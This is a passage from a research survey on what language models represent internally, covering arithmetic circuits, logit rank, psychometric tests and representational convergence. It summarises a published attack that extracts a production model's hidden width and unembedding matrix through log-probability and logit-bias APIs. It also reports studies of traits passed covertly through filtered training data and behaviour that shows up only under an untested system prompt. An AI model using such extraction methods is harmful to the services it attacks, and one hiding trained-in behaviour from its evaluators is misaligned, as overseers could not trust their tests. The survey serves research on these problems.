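| 114 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The circle with a period of 100 barely separates 14 from 15, but the one with a period of 2 separates them easily. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two neurons that track odd and even sums, probability shifted to neighbouring answers, as we would expect from the table. When they copied activations between prompts, Llama sometimes produced 114 instead of 14, which may also be because the two numbers fall at the same point on every circle in the table.

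Combining angles requires multiplication, because cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. Each of Llama's MLP neurons multiplies two numbers, its "gate" and "up" results. In questions about the time of day, one neuron's gate result is high when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its up result is high when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. The neuron therefore responds to questions such as "six hours after 15:00".

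On its own, this neuron looks like a heuristic that covers only one of the 25 possible pairs of remainders after division by five. But its output combines with those of the other neurons with the same period to give the correct angle for the sum. Much of the disagreement therefore arises because Nikankin and colleagues describe what single neurons respond to, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe what the neurons calculate together.

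Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons cover every case, as a general method would. In Llama, the addition is more general than the next step, which converts the sum into a month. The model got 82% of month questions right when the interval was a year or less, and most of its errors came when the answer passed December. Feucht and colleagues also looked at questions with longer intervals that Llama had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30. In 63% of their interventions, the activations still contained the correct sum, so Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the result into a month.

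The circles also reflect how people write numbers. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in different bases. Probes could recover remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and by 3, 5 and 15 in base 15, but did no better than guessing in base 16. They attribute this to the fact that 10 and 15 are products of two numbers with no common factor, so a digit's value splits into two simpler remainders, whereas 16 cannot be split this way.

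A network can also move from shortcuts to a general method during training. Beckmann and Queloz describe "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples but does badly on new ones, then much later starts to get the new ones right. Measures of its internal complexity often fall as this happens, which suggests that a simpler rule has replaced the memorised examples.

### Good outputs from disorganised networks

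In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argued that a network can produce the right output and still be badly organised inside. They compared small networks that draw the same picture by calculating a colour for each pixel from its coordinates. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by choosing which ones to breed. The researchers trained others by gradient descent to copy those pictures. Each neuron has a value at every pixel, so they could display its output as a picture.

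The evolved networks had neurons and weights with recognisable roles. For example, changing a single weight in a network that drew a skull could open and close the skull's mouth. The trained networks drew the same skull by combining unrelated pieces. Kumar and colleagues call this a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network computes one thing separately in several places, and entangled because things that should be independent change together. They suspect that large models have the same problem, and that it makes them worse at generalising, being creative and learning new things.

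These networks are very different from language models. Training a network to copy one picture does little to produce reusable parts. People had also selected the evolved pictures over many generations, so the training algorithm was not the only difference.

The evidence of fracture in other networks is mixed. All but one of the neurons that Llama uses to add months, weekdays and hours are among the 28 it uses for ordinary addition, which is the opposite of fracture. Chawla and colleagues' networks also shared a board between games. But Llama can usually identify the month six months after August and yet cannot do explicit arithmetic modulo 12, which is nearly the same problem. The overlapping methods in Nanda and colleagues' Othello endgames are another sign of fracture. Beckmann and Queloz see "parallel mechanisms" as evidence that any understanding in language models is radically different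 from human understanding.

### Tests on larger models

Vafa and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models. In their 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every puzzle about how three people were seated. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often accepted different further clues after each set, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 for treating such sets alike. In the 2025 study, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly predicted forces poorly when given ten examples per solar system. That test covered only five solar systems, and the prompts did not identify the numbers as forces.

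More recent tests also show weaknesses. In *World Agent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to run a simulated world by working out the consequences of events. Scores fell steadily as the researchers removed ready-made structure from the world, and every model was weakest at checking causal relations.

In *Grid-Bench*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave six models a grid of about 256 cells, the rules for changing it and a list of events, and asked for the final grid. The models had to answer in one response without tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 95% of grids completely right after one event but only 13% after 64.

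Occasional slips could produce this fall even in a system with a world model. A system that handled each event correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get about 14% of grids right after 64 events. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong answers after 16 events had at most five wrong cells, which suggests that it was following the grid fairly closely.

Outputs alone cannot show whether these models keep an internal grid. Three of the six (GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5) have published weights, so researchers could look for a grid in their activations and alter it, as they did with the Othello board.

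## What can be inferred from a model's outputs alone?

The companies that build the most capable language models mostly keep the weights private, so outside researchers have to work with the outputs. From the logits, they can determine one fact about a model's internals almost exactly. Most other conclusions from outputs depend on assumptions about what produced those outputs.

### The rank of the logits

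Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens, "cat", "dog", "7" and "3", and its last residual-stream vector h has two numbers. The rows of its unembedding matrix are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 1).

| Prompt | h (hidden) | cat | dog | 7 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| B | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| C | (3, 4) | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1 |

An observer who sees only the four columns of logits can notice that row C is the sum of rows A and B. Any further prompt would also give a weighted sum of A and B, because two numbers determine all four logits. The rank of a table is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums give all the others. Here it is 2, the width of h.

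In a real model the logits are Wh, where h has d numbers, so the logit vectors from any number of prompts have rank at most d. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this to estimate d, the model's width. They collected logits for more than d random prompts and calculated the singular values of the resulting table, which measure how far the logit vectors extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. Rounding errors keep the surplus values slightly above zero, so they estimated the width from where the values drop most sharply. For Pythia-1.4B, which has a width of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 values. For the smallest GPT-2, which has a width of 768, it came after 757, and they found that this model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

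If a service returns log-probabilities instead of logits, every entry in a vector is shifted by the same unknown constant, which the observer can remove by subtracting the vector's average. The rule is not exact for a model like Gemma 2 2B, which damps large logits. In 2024, no commercial service that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the logits, but some returned log-probabilities for the most likely tokens and let users raise the logits of tokens they chose. The researchers could work out all the logits by pushing different tokens into the list of most likely ones. They found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for OpenAI's ada and babbage models, and also recovered the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the method harder or more expensive to use.

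The same data also determine the unembedding matrix W, but only up to an unknown invertible matrix, because multiplying W by such a matrix and the last vector h by its inverse leaves every prediction unchanged. Carlini and colleagues extracted W in this sense from ada and babbage for less than $20. An observer who has recovered W this way still does not learn what any of the numbers in h represents.

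In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) asked whether something similar holds beyond the next token. They built a table with one row for each beginning of a text and, for each of many possible continuations, a set of columns for the logits of the token that follows it. The table's rank cannot exceed d with one continuation, but the architecture would allow a rank of up to 1,000d with 1,000 continuations, because the last vector depends on the beginning and the continuation together. If the rank is low, a short list of numbers about the beginning is enough to predict the model's response to any continuation.

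In the open model OLMo-7b, the i-th singular value of the table shrinks roughly as i^(−α), with α about 0.54. When α is above 0.5, a fixed number of dimensions is enough for any chosen accuracy, however large the table, but when α is below 0.5, the number needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to the table's size. An untrained OLMo-1b had an α of 0.37, so the pattern comes from training.

The fixed number of dimensions can be very large when α is this close to the threshold. If the power law held exactly for an infinite table, capturing half of the table's total squared size would take about 9,000 dimensions, and capturing 90% would take tens of trillions.

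Rougher approximations still work well. Golowich and colleagues used a regression to express one beginning as a weighted sum of others, then generated a continuation by applying the same weights to OLMo-1b's logits after those others. Over 15 tokens, the resulting predictions were closer to OLMo-1b's own than an earlier training snapshot's predictions were. When the other beginnings were shuffled nonsense, the match was less close but still better than the snapshot's.

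They also proved that a language model has a rank of at most d in this sense exactly when a simple latent-variable model can reproduce it. That model keeps a state x of d numbers, multiplies it by a matrix that depends on each new token, and predicts the next token from the result:

xₜ = A(tokenₜ) xₜ₋₁

p(next token) = softmax(B xₜ)

The matrices can also change with the position in the text. A follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), relies on the same equivalence and notes that logits have much more structure than raw probabilities. But the equivalence describes only the model's behavior, and a transformer does not calculate its predictions by updating a single state in this way.

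A language model's outputs are usually compatible with many latent-variable models. Suppose a language model asked to sort a list uses one of two algorithms, each half of the time. One description is that it first picks a strategy z and then writes the answer accordingly. Another description has no z. The model writes one token at a time, and its first few words happen to commit it to one algorithm. Each answer has the same probability under both descriptions.

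Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) ran into this problem in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* when they tried to extract strategies from a model's responses. Standard training methods left the latent variable z unused because a description that ignored it already fitted the responses perfectly. They recovered known strategies only after changing the objective to favour a z that explains the tokens the model is most uncertain about, a preference that the outputs alone did not supply.

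### Common factors in benchmark scores

Spearman inferred a general ability from the correlations between people's test scores, and researchers now apply the same method to language models. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) treats benchmarks as test items and models as the people taking the test. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

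This factor may reflect model size rather than general intelligence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that factors of this kind often stand in for size, which has no counterpart in studies of people. Kearns fitted a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores, with some measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared, and the estimated capabilities predicted scores on new benchmarks better than an approach based on principal components.

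Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used data on more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks. In the structure they preferred, a model's performance on benchmark k has two sources:

performance = a·g + b·sₖ + error

where g is a general factor and sₖ is specific to the benchmark. The general factor rose steeply with size. Among the specific factors, only the one for MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, clearly did the same. Training models to follow instructions raised the specific factor for instruction following and seemed to lower the one for "soft reasoning", although the second effect was much less stable.

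With a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, a model with g = 1 and every sₖ at 0 has an expected score of 0.8 on every benchmark, and so does a model with g = 0.25 and every sₖ at 1. Distinguishing these two profiles therefore requires the answers to individual questions, not just benchmark totals. The distinction matters most at the top of the leaderboard. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by g, only one of those in the original top 1% stayed there, though about 90% remained in the top tenth.

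A good fit is weak evidence for any of these structures. The more flexible ones could still fit well after the researchers randomly reassigned questions to benchmarks. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because many entries are modified copies of a few original models.

A larger limitation is that factor analysis explains only differences between models. If every model had the same internal calendar, the calendar would cause no differences in scores, so no factor would correspond to it. Conversely, size explains many differences between models, but no model computes its own size as a variable.

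### Questionnaires and measurement invariance

Researchers also give language models personality and values questionnaires written for people. The resulting scores mean the same thing as human scores only if the questionnaire has measurement invariance. This means that, among respondents with the same level of the trait, the distribution of answers does not depend on which group they belong to:

P(answers | trait, group) = P(answers | trait)

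Psychologists usually check this with a version of Spearman's equation:

xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + eᵢ

where xᵢ is the answer to item i, ξ is the trait, and αᵢ is the average answer when ξ is zero. Full invariance requires αᵢ, λᵢ and the distribution of the error to be the same in both groups. A weaker version, metric invariance, requires only equal loadings.

In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) discuss the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is supposed to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on that trait was 0.60, so the trait explained 36% of the variance in answers. When they gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 100 times, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variance, and the item's loading on neuroticism was almost the same, at 0.24. They had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. *Challenging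 the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) had already reported loadings that differed substantially from human ones.

In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) compared questionnaire answers from 365 people with about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models. They tested whether the answers to one standard questionnaire reflected the six personality factors it is meant to measure. In the GPT-3.5 data, the estimated correlations between factors exceeded 1, which is impossible. For GPT-4 the calculation did not reach a solution, and GPT-4 Turbo's answers varied too little to analyse. On a second questionnaire, about traits such as sadism and entitlement, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each gave answers to different questions that had too little in common for factor analysis.

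The human data fitted the six factors only moderately well, so the benchmark was not very high. A more serious problem is that repeated answers from one model differ because software picks tokens at random, which is more like giving one person the same questionnaire 400 times than surveying 400 people. These studies show that the human scoring key does not apply to such data, but they cannot rule out stable differences between models.

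Much of what questionnaires measure in language models seems to be a habit of agreeing or disagreeing regardless of content. Questionnaires usually include reversed items, such as "I am quiet" in a measure of extraversion. *GYROval* (2026) cites evidence that scores on normal and reversed items correlate negatively in people (−0.69 to −0.82), as they should, but positively in language models (+0.61 to +0.81). This response bias accounts for 9–16% of the variance in people's answers and 81–90% in the models'.

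This bias can even make a model look human. A respondent who picks 4 out of 5 for every item scores 4 on normal items and 2 on reverse-scored ones. If there are equal numbers of each, the average is 3, which is within the range of human averages that Sühr and colleagues cite (2.89 to 3.66).

However, human groups can also fail a test of invariance. *GYROval* notes that a well-known index of human values fails such a test across countries, and that researchers disagree about how strict the test should be.

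Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers grouped into five factors, including guardedness and verbosity. These factors appeared again in separate halves of the data, but none matched the standard human personality traits.

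Contreras then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them. The average correlation between a model's description of itself and the human ratings was 0.09, though it was 0.40 for verbosity. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Human raters and AI judges agreed much better with each other, at 0.51, so the replies contained consistent differences.

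With only 25 models, the estimates for single factors are imprecise. Still, the five factors seem to be real regularities in how models describe themselves, but seem to predict little about how they behave. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) scores a model by the probability it assigns to responses that express each value or trait, rather than by its self-descriptions.

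### Asking a model to name a hidden quantity

Researchers can test inferences from outputs more directly if they choose the latent variable themselves. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, gave five well-known cities code names and trained GPT-3.5 to predict their distances and directions from other cities. For example, one question was about the distance between "City 50337" and Sydney, and the answer was 16,900 km. The training data did not include the fact that City 50337 was Paris.

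Knowing only that a city is 16,900 km from Sydney places it somewhere on a circle about 3,100 km in radius, centred on a point in the North Atlantic. A second distance usually narrows this to two places, and a third to one. The researchers also added noise to the distances and used only reference cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no single example would reveal the location.

The researchers trained ten models, each on 25,225 examples, about 5,000 for each hidden city. The models correctly named the city behind a code name 56% of the time on average. They also gave a probability of 57% to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. GPT-3.5 essentially failed at these questions when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of training it on them, which suggests that the trained models had inferred the cities during training rather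 than while answering.

Another test used coins with either a 0.7 or a 0.8 chance of heads. Heads is only 1.14 times as likely with the 0.8 coin, so one toss is weak evidence of which coin it is, and telling them apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. The models were not very accurate in absolute terms, but those trained on the 0.8 coin gave "0.8" a higher probability. The researchers could use this difference to identify the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models.

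Models trained on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could often write its definition in Python, though they struggled with more complicated functions. When each example came from one of two functions and the text named neither, the models did better than chance but poorly.

Later work extended this to the models' own behavior. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), models trained to choose risky options could report "I am risky". *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that learned to write insecure code and then stated that its code was insecure. Another model, trained on nineteenth-century bird names, behaved in general as if it were living in that century. A hidden quantity can also be a source's reliability. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) discusses evidence that models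 learn more from sources that other training data have confirmed.

These reports of risky choices and insecure code seem to conflict with Contreras's results, but the researchers had trained a single strong habit into their models, while Contreras compared milder differences between ordinary models. The researchers also knew which habit they had trained in. Without that knowledge, a researcher couldn't tell a correct self-description from one that is only plausible.

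The city experiment is good evidence that a model has acquired a latent variable, because the questions about food and countries look nothing like the training examples. It does not show what form the information takes. The model might represent the city's coordinates, or training might have linked the code name to what the model already knew about Paris.

### What outputs can leave out

A trait can affect a model's outputs in ways no reader can see. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else and train a "student" model on the rest. In some cases, the student then answers "cat" more often than it did before this training when asked for its favourite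 animal.

One proposed explanation follows from the low rank of the logits. In the tiny model above, raising the logit of "cat" by 1 while leaving "dog" unchanged also raises "7" by 1 and lowers "3" by 1. A teacher with its "cat" logit raised in this way would therefore output more 7s and fewer 3s, and a student trained to copy those digits would become more likely to output "cat".

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile and depends on LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a correction of limited rank to each matrix. The preference for cats was transmitted best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, and the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the explanation may differ for these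 models.

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and later tokens can depend on those steps. But the models also do a lot of computation for each token that the text doesn't show. Treutlein and colleagues point out that their models could use what they had learned without stating it. For example, a model can name a typical food of City 50337, the label for Paris in its training data, without mentioning Paris.

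An explanation can also be correct without describing the model's own method. If Llama were asked how it found the month six months after August, it could list the months from September to February. That derivation would be valid, but Feucht and colleagues found that the model adds six and eight. A researcher can test whether the model relies on a written step by changing that step and seeing whether the answer changes, but this test does not reveal steps that the model never wrote down.

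Finally, researchers can only try a limited number of prompts. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. During training, the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) told the Qwen model that it was ChatGPT. With the same system prompt, the trained model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about animals. With Qwen's usual system prompt, it mentioned them in 0.9%, down from 8.9% before training. A researcher who tested only the usual prompt would have concluded that the training had made the model less likely to mention wolves.

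More tests of the same kind would not have helped. If a behavior never appears in 3,000 randomly chosen prompts, a researcher can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about one in 1,000 prompts chosen the same way. This estimate does not apply to a system prompt that the researcher could not have drawn.

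## Do models that behave alike have the same structure inside?

Two language models can assign the same next-token probabilities after every text and still have different activations, because the unembedding matrix can cancel the multiplication of the last residual-stream vector h by an invertible matrix A. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that, under one condition, the last vectors of two such models can differ only by such a multiplication.

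### Identical probabilities

The proof is short. Let a and b be two tokens with unembedding rows wₐ and w_b. The softmax denominator cancels in the ratio of their probabilities, so after a text x

log(p(a) / p(b)) = (wₐ − w_b) · h(x)

A second model with the same probabilities must give the same value with its own rows and its own h. If both models have width d, then d pairs of tokens give d linear equations. Solving them gives the second model's h(x) as a matrix times the first model's h(x), and the matrix is the same for every text.

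The equations have a solution only if they are independent. Each model therefore needs at least d + 1 tokens whose rows differ in d independent directions, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. This is easy to meet with a large vocabulary like GPT-2's, which has about 50,000 tokens for a width of 768 to 1,600. But Carlini and colleagues found that the logits of the smallest GPT-2 use only 757 of its 768 dimensions, so it may narrowly miss a strict form of the condition, in which case its outputs leave the other 11 dimensions undetermined.

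A linear map can change the geometry greatly. If winter is at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), and A multiplies the first coordinate by 10, the circle through the seasons becomes a long ellipse. Spring is now 2 units from autumn but about 10 from winter, so its nearest neighbour is the opposite season. Another choice of A could change the right angle between winter and spring, or mix the two coordinates so that neither axis keeps its old meaning.

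Some properties stay the same under every such map. The seasons keep their order around the loop, midpoints remain midpoints, and parallelograms such as the one for "king" and "queen" remain parallelograms. Any linear probe that works on one model has an exact counterpart on the other.

The theorem covers only the last vector, which two models could compute through quite different circuits. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of one model's activations that correlate best with weighted sums of the other's. The correlations between models were stronger at the last layer than at the three earlier layers they tried. This fits the theorem, although the four models do not give identical probabilities.

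### Nearly identical probabilities

Separately trained models never match exactly. The usual measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p, q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

The KL divergence between two models is the extra loss from predicting with one model's distribution, q, when the tokens follow the other's, p. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that this divergence can be as small as we like even when no linear map relates the two models' last vectors.

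A small version of their construction has four tokens, each with an unembedding vector of length 10. When a text makes one token nearly certain, the last vector has length 1 and points in that token's direction. The table shows the logits for a text that should end in "cat".

| Token | Direction in model 1 | Direction in model 2 | Logit in model 1 | Logit in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | east | east | 10 | 10 |
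| dog | north | west | 0 | −10 |
| car | west | north | −10 | 0 |
| bus | south | south | 0 | 0 |

Both models give "cat" a probability above 99.99%, and the KL divergence is about 0.0005 for this and the other three kinds of text. But the vectors for "cat" and "car" texts point in opposite directions in model 1 and are at right angles in model 2. A linear map keeps opposite vectors opposite, so no linear map can turn model 1's vectors into model 2's.

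The models differ only in how they rank the unlikely words, which hardly affects the loss. Nielsen and colleagues point out that ordinary text, too, often has only a few plausible next tokens. When they lengthened the unembedding vectors from 3 to 18 in their own simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related vectors, never rose above 0.001.

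They found a similar rearrangement in two image classifiers trained in the same way. One placed trucks between cars and ships, the other between cars and horses. The two had almost equal losses and a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. They matched in performance more than in their output probabilities, which had a KL divergence of about 1.1. The classifiers also had to fit ten classes into two dimensions, which leaves few classes next to each other. In other experiments, wider networks agreed more closely.

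Differences between logits are more informative. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proved that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D² / (dμ)

where D² is the average squared distance between the two models' logit vectors (with each vector's average subtracted), and μ is the variance of one model's logits in the direction where they vary least, among the d directions they use. In the example above, D² is 200, d is 2 and μ is 100, so the theorem guarantees only that the correlation is at least 0. It is actually 0.5. A guarantee of 0.99 would require a D² of 2.

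If no token's probability ever falls below some value τ, a small KL divergence does limit D², but only to 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With 256,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/256,000, so the multiplier is at least about 160 million.

This matters for distillation, in which developers train a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", usually by minimising KL divergence. In one of Nielsen and colleagues' artificial tasks, every student was 99.9% accurate, but the mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.58 for students trained on KL divergence and 0.999 for those trained on logits. In a task with pictures of birds, linear probes for traits such as crest colour did little better than chance on the KL students but worked fairly well on the logit students. The logit students in both tasks also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so the comparison is not perfectly clean,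 and none of these networks was a language model.

### Latent concepts

So far, the results relate one model to another. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, relate a model to the latent variables behind the text. They assume that a set of discrete concepts c, such as topic or sentiment, produces both the text so far, x, and the next token, y:

p(x, y) = Σ_c p(c) p(x | c) p(y | c)

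Their theorem is that a model trained on next-token prediction then has, approximately,

h(x) ≈ A ℓ(x) + b

where ℓ(x) lists the logarithm of the probability of every combination of concept values, given the text, and A and b are fixed. This would help to explain why linear probes find concepts, since the log-odds of a concept are a difference between such logarithms.

The transformers that Shai and colleagues studied seemed to represent the probabilities themselves rather than their log-odds, which would give the representation a different shape. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 are close together on a linear scale but almost evenly spaced in log-odds.

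The theorem requires a good deal:

- The model must predict the true probabilities perfectly and meet the diversity condition.
- The text and the next token together must almost determine the concepts.
- The probabilities of the concepts must be nearly the same whichever of the chosen next tokens we learn about, with or without the text.

Liu and colleagues defend the last requirement by noting that many tokens can express one concept. But this requirement shrinks the differences between tokens that they use to build A, so the main term of the formula shrinks along with the error.

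Twenty yes-or-no concepts have about a million combinations, while h has only a few thousand numbers. The matrix A therefore cannot be invertible, and different beliefs about the concepts can produce the same h, so those beliefs cannot always be fully recovered from h. Liu and colleagues report results consistent with the theorem in simulations and in Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models. These results support a linear relation between h and the tested concepts, but they cannot confirm that the text came from a process like the one in the theorem.

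### Comparing real models

A vision model and a language model have different inputs and outputs, so none of these theorems applies to them. Researchers can still compare which inputs each model treats as similar. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as networks grow and learn more tasks, they are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", whatever kind of data they learn from. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects.

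Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they used a vision model to find the ten most similar pictures, and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to its caption. They then counted how many of the ten pictures had their captions among the ten captions. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average fraction that matched. Language models that predicted text better had higher scores with vision models.

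Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses all the similarities. Let Kᵢⱼ be the dot product of one model's vectors for inputs i and j, after centring, and let Lᵢⱼ be the same for the other model. Then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

which is the cosine similarity between the two tables. Rotating a model's activations changes neither measure, but stretching them can change both, as it changed spring's nearest neighbour. Two models with identical outputs could therefore get a low score, and a high score is evidence of more agreement than Roeder and colleagues' theorem guarantees.

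### What inflates the scores

Raw similarity scores can be high even for models with unrelated representations. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that the CKA of two unrelated sets of vectors grows with the ratio of their width to the number of inputs. This ratio reached 8 in their repeat of Huh and colleagues' experiment. Depth also raises scores, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs.

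To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair, and did this many times. If s is the real score and τ is a score that only 5% of shuffled analyses exceed, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. After calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances, and called this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

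*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives another reason to distrust raw CKA. It reports an average score of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, so a high score may reflect what the architectures have in common before training.

One weakness of the nearest-neighbour result is that it used only 1,024 pictures, so the closest match to a car may be any other car. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a larger collection, the closest match might be a car in the same pose for the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for the language model. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data did not show this drop. For vision and language models, the score stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with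 the collection, so they do seem to agree on broad categories.

Later studies disagree about which properties converge. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) linked all the inputs in each model with the shortest possible network. Better models shared more of these links, even after calibration, which suggested agreement on a global scale. But in *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour.

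Shi and colleagues also found that Gröger and colleagues' correction can itself remove a trend. For one family of language models, calibrating the best score over all layers changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, but the trend kept its direction when they compared fixed layers instead. It is therefore still unclear whether the overall geometry converges.

### Agreement between language models

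Picozzi compared models by their outputs in September 2026, which avoids the problem of stretched activations. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, gave ten models the same texts and measured how far apart each model's predictions were for every pair of texts. The measure was the Fisher–Rao distance, which for two sets of probabilities is

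2 arccos(Σₖ √(pₖqₖ))

The distance between two predictions is zero if they are identical and π if they have no tokens in common. The models included transformers and recurrent networks with up to seven billion weights. The models' rankings of these distances had an average correlation of 0.88. For distances between activations, the correlation was 0.62 in the middle layers and 0.61 in the last.

The higher figure measures similarity in behavior. Since all these models learned to predict similar text, they could behave alike even if they compute their predictions differently. The last layer's low figure is consistent with Roeder and colleagues' GPT-2 result, which used canonical correlation. That measure is unaffected by invertible linear transformations of the activations, but such transformations can change the distances between activations, which the low figure is based on.

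Other evidence suggests that real models differ by less than an arbitrary linear map. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) calculated, for each word, the direction in a layer's activations that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later. Across 23 language models from five families, the arrangement of these directions had an average chance-corrected CKA of 0.78 in late layers. The unembedding vectors alone reached 0.64.

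They then fitted a rotation from one model's directions to another's on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 other words. Adding a rotated direction to the second model's activations shifted its output toward the intended word. The effect was 92% as large as with the best unrestricted linear map. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the models have similar angles between their directions, even though their outputs don't determine those angles. The result covers only the average effects of single words, and two models could match on those while processing a particular sentence differently.

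A rotation also worked between text and images. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only on text. They added a rotated copy of it to the image activations of Qwen3-VL, which also accepts images. When given a photo of a dog, Qwen3-VL then output "elephant".

### Shared text or a shared world

Models could develop similar representations because they learn from similar data, or because different data reflect the same world. Huh and colleagues favour the second explanation. They argue that few representations work well for many tasks, and that larger networks are more likely to find the best one.

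Agreement between language models is poor evidence that they have learned the structure of the world, since they train on much of the same text. Picozzi trained three kinds of network on pairs of artificial languages with the same token frequencies but different rules. The rules determined almost all of the geometry of the outputs, and the kind of network made little difference. These languages did not describe a world, so convergence does not require one.

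Comparisons with vision models trained without text are a better test, because shared text cannot directly explain any similarity. Murphy and Brostow's rotations also worked, in both directions, between language models and 19 such image classifiers. Picozzi found a correlation of 0.39 between the distances in language models and those in one such vision model, and 84% of it remained after controlling for how often words appear together in text. Human choices might explain part of these results, because people decide what to photograph as well as what to write about, and people chose the 1,000 categories that the classifiers learned.

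The two explanations also overlap, because the world shapes the text. "Ski" appears near "December" because people ski when there is snow. The explanations differ where the text distorts the world. For example, Karkada and colleagues' curve of years has kinks at the two world wars. The kinks follow the text, since years themselves pass at a constant rate.

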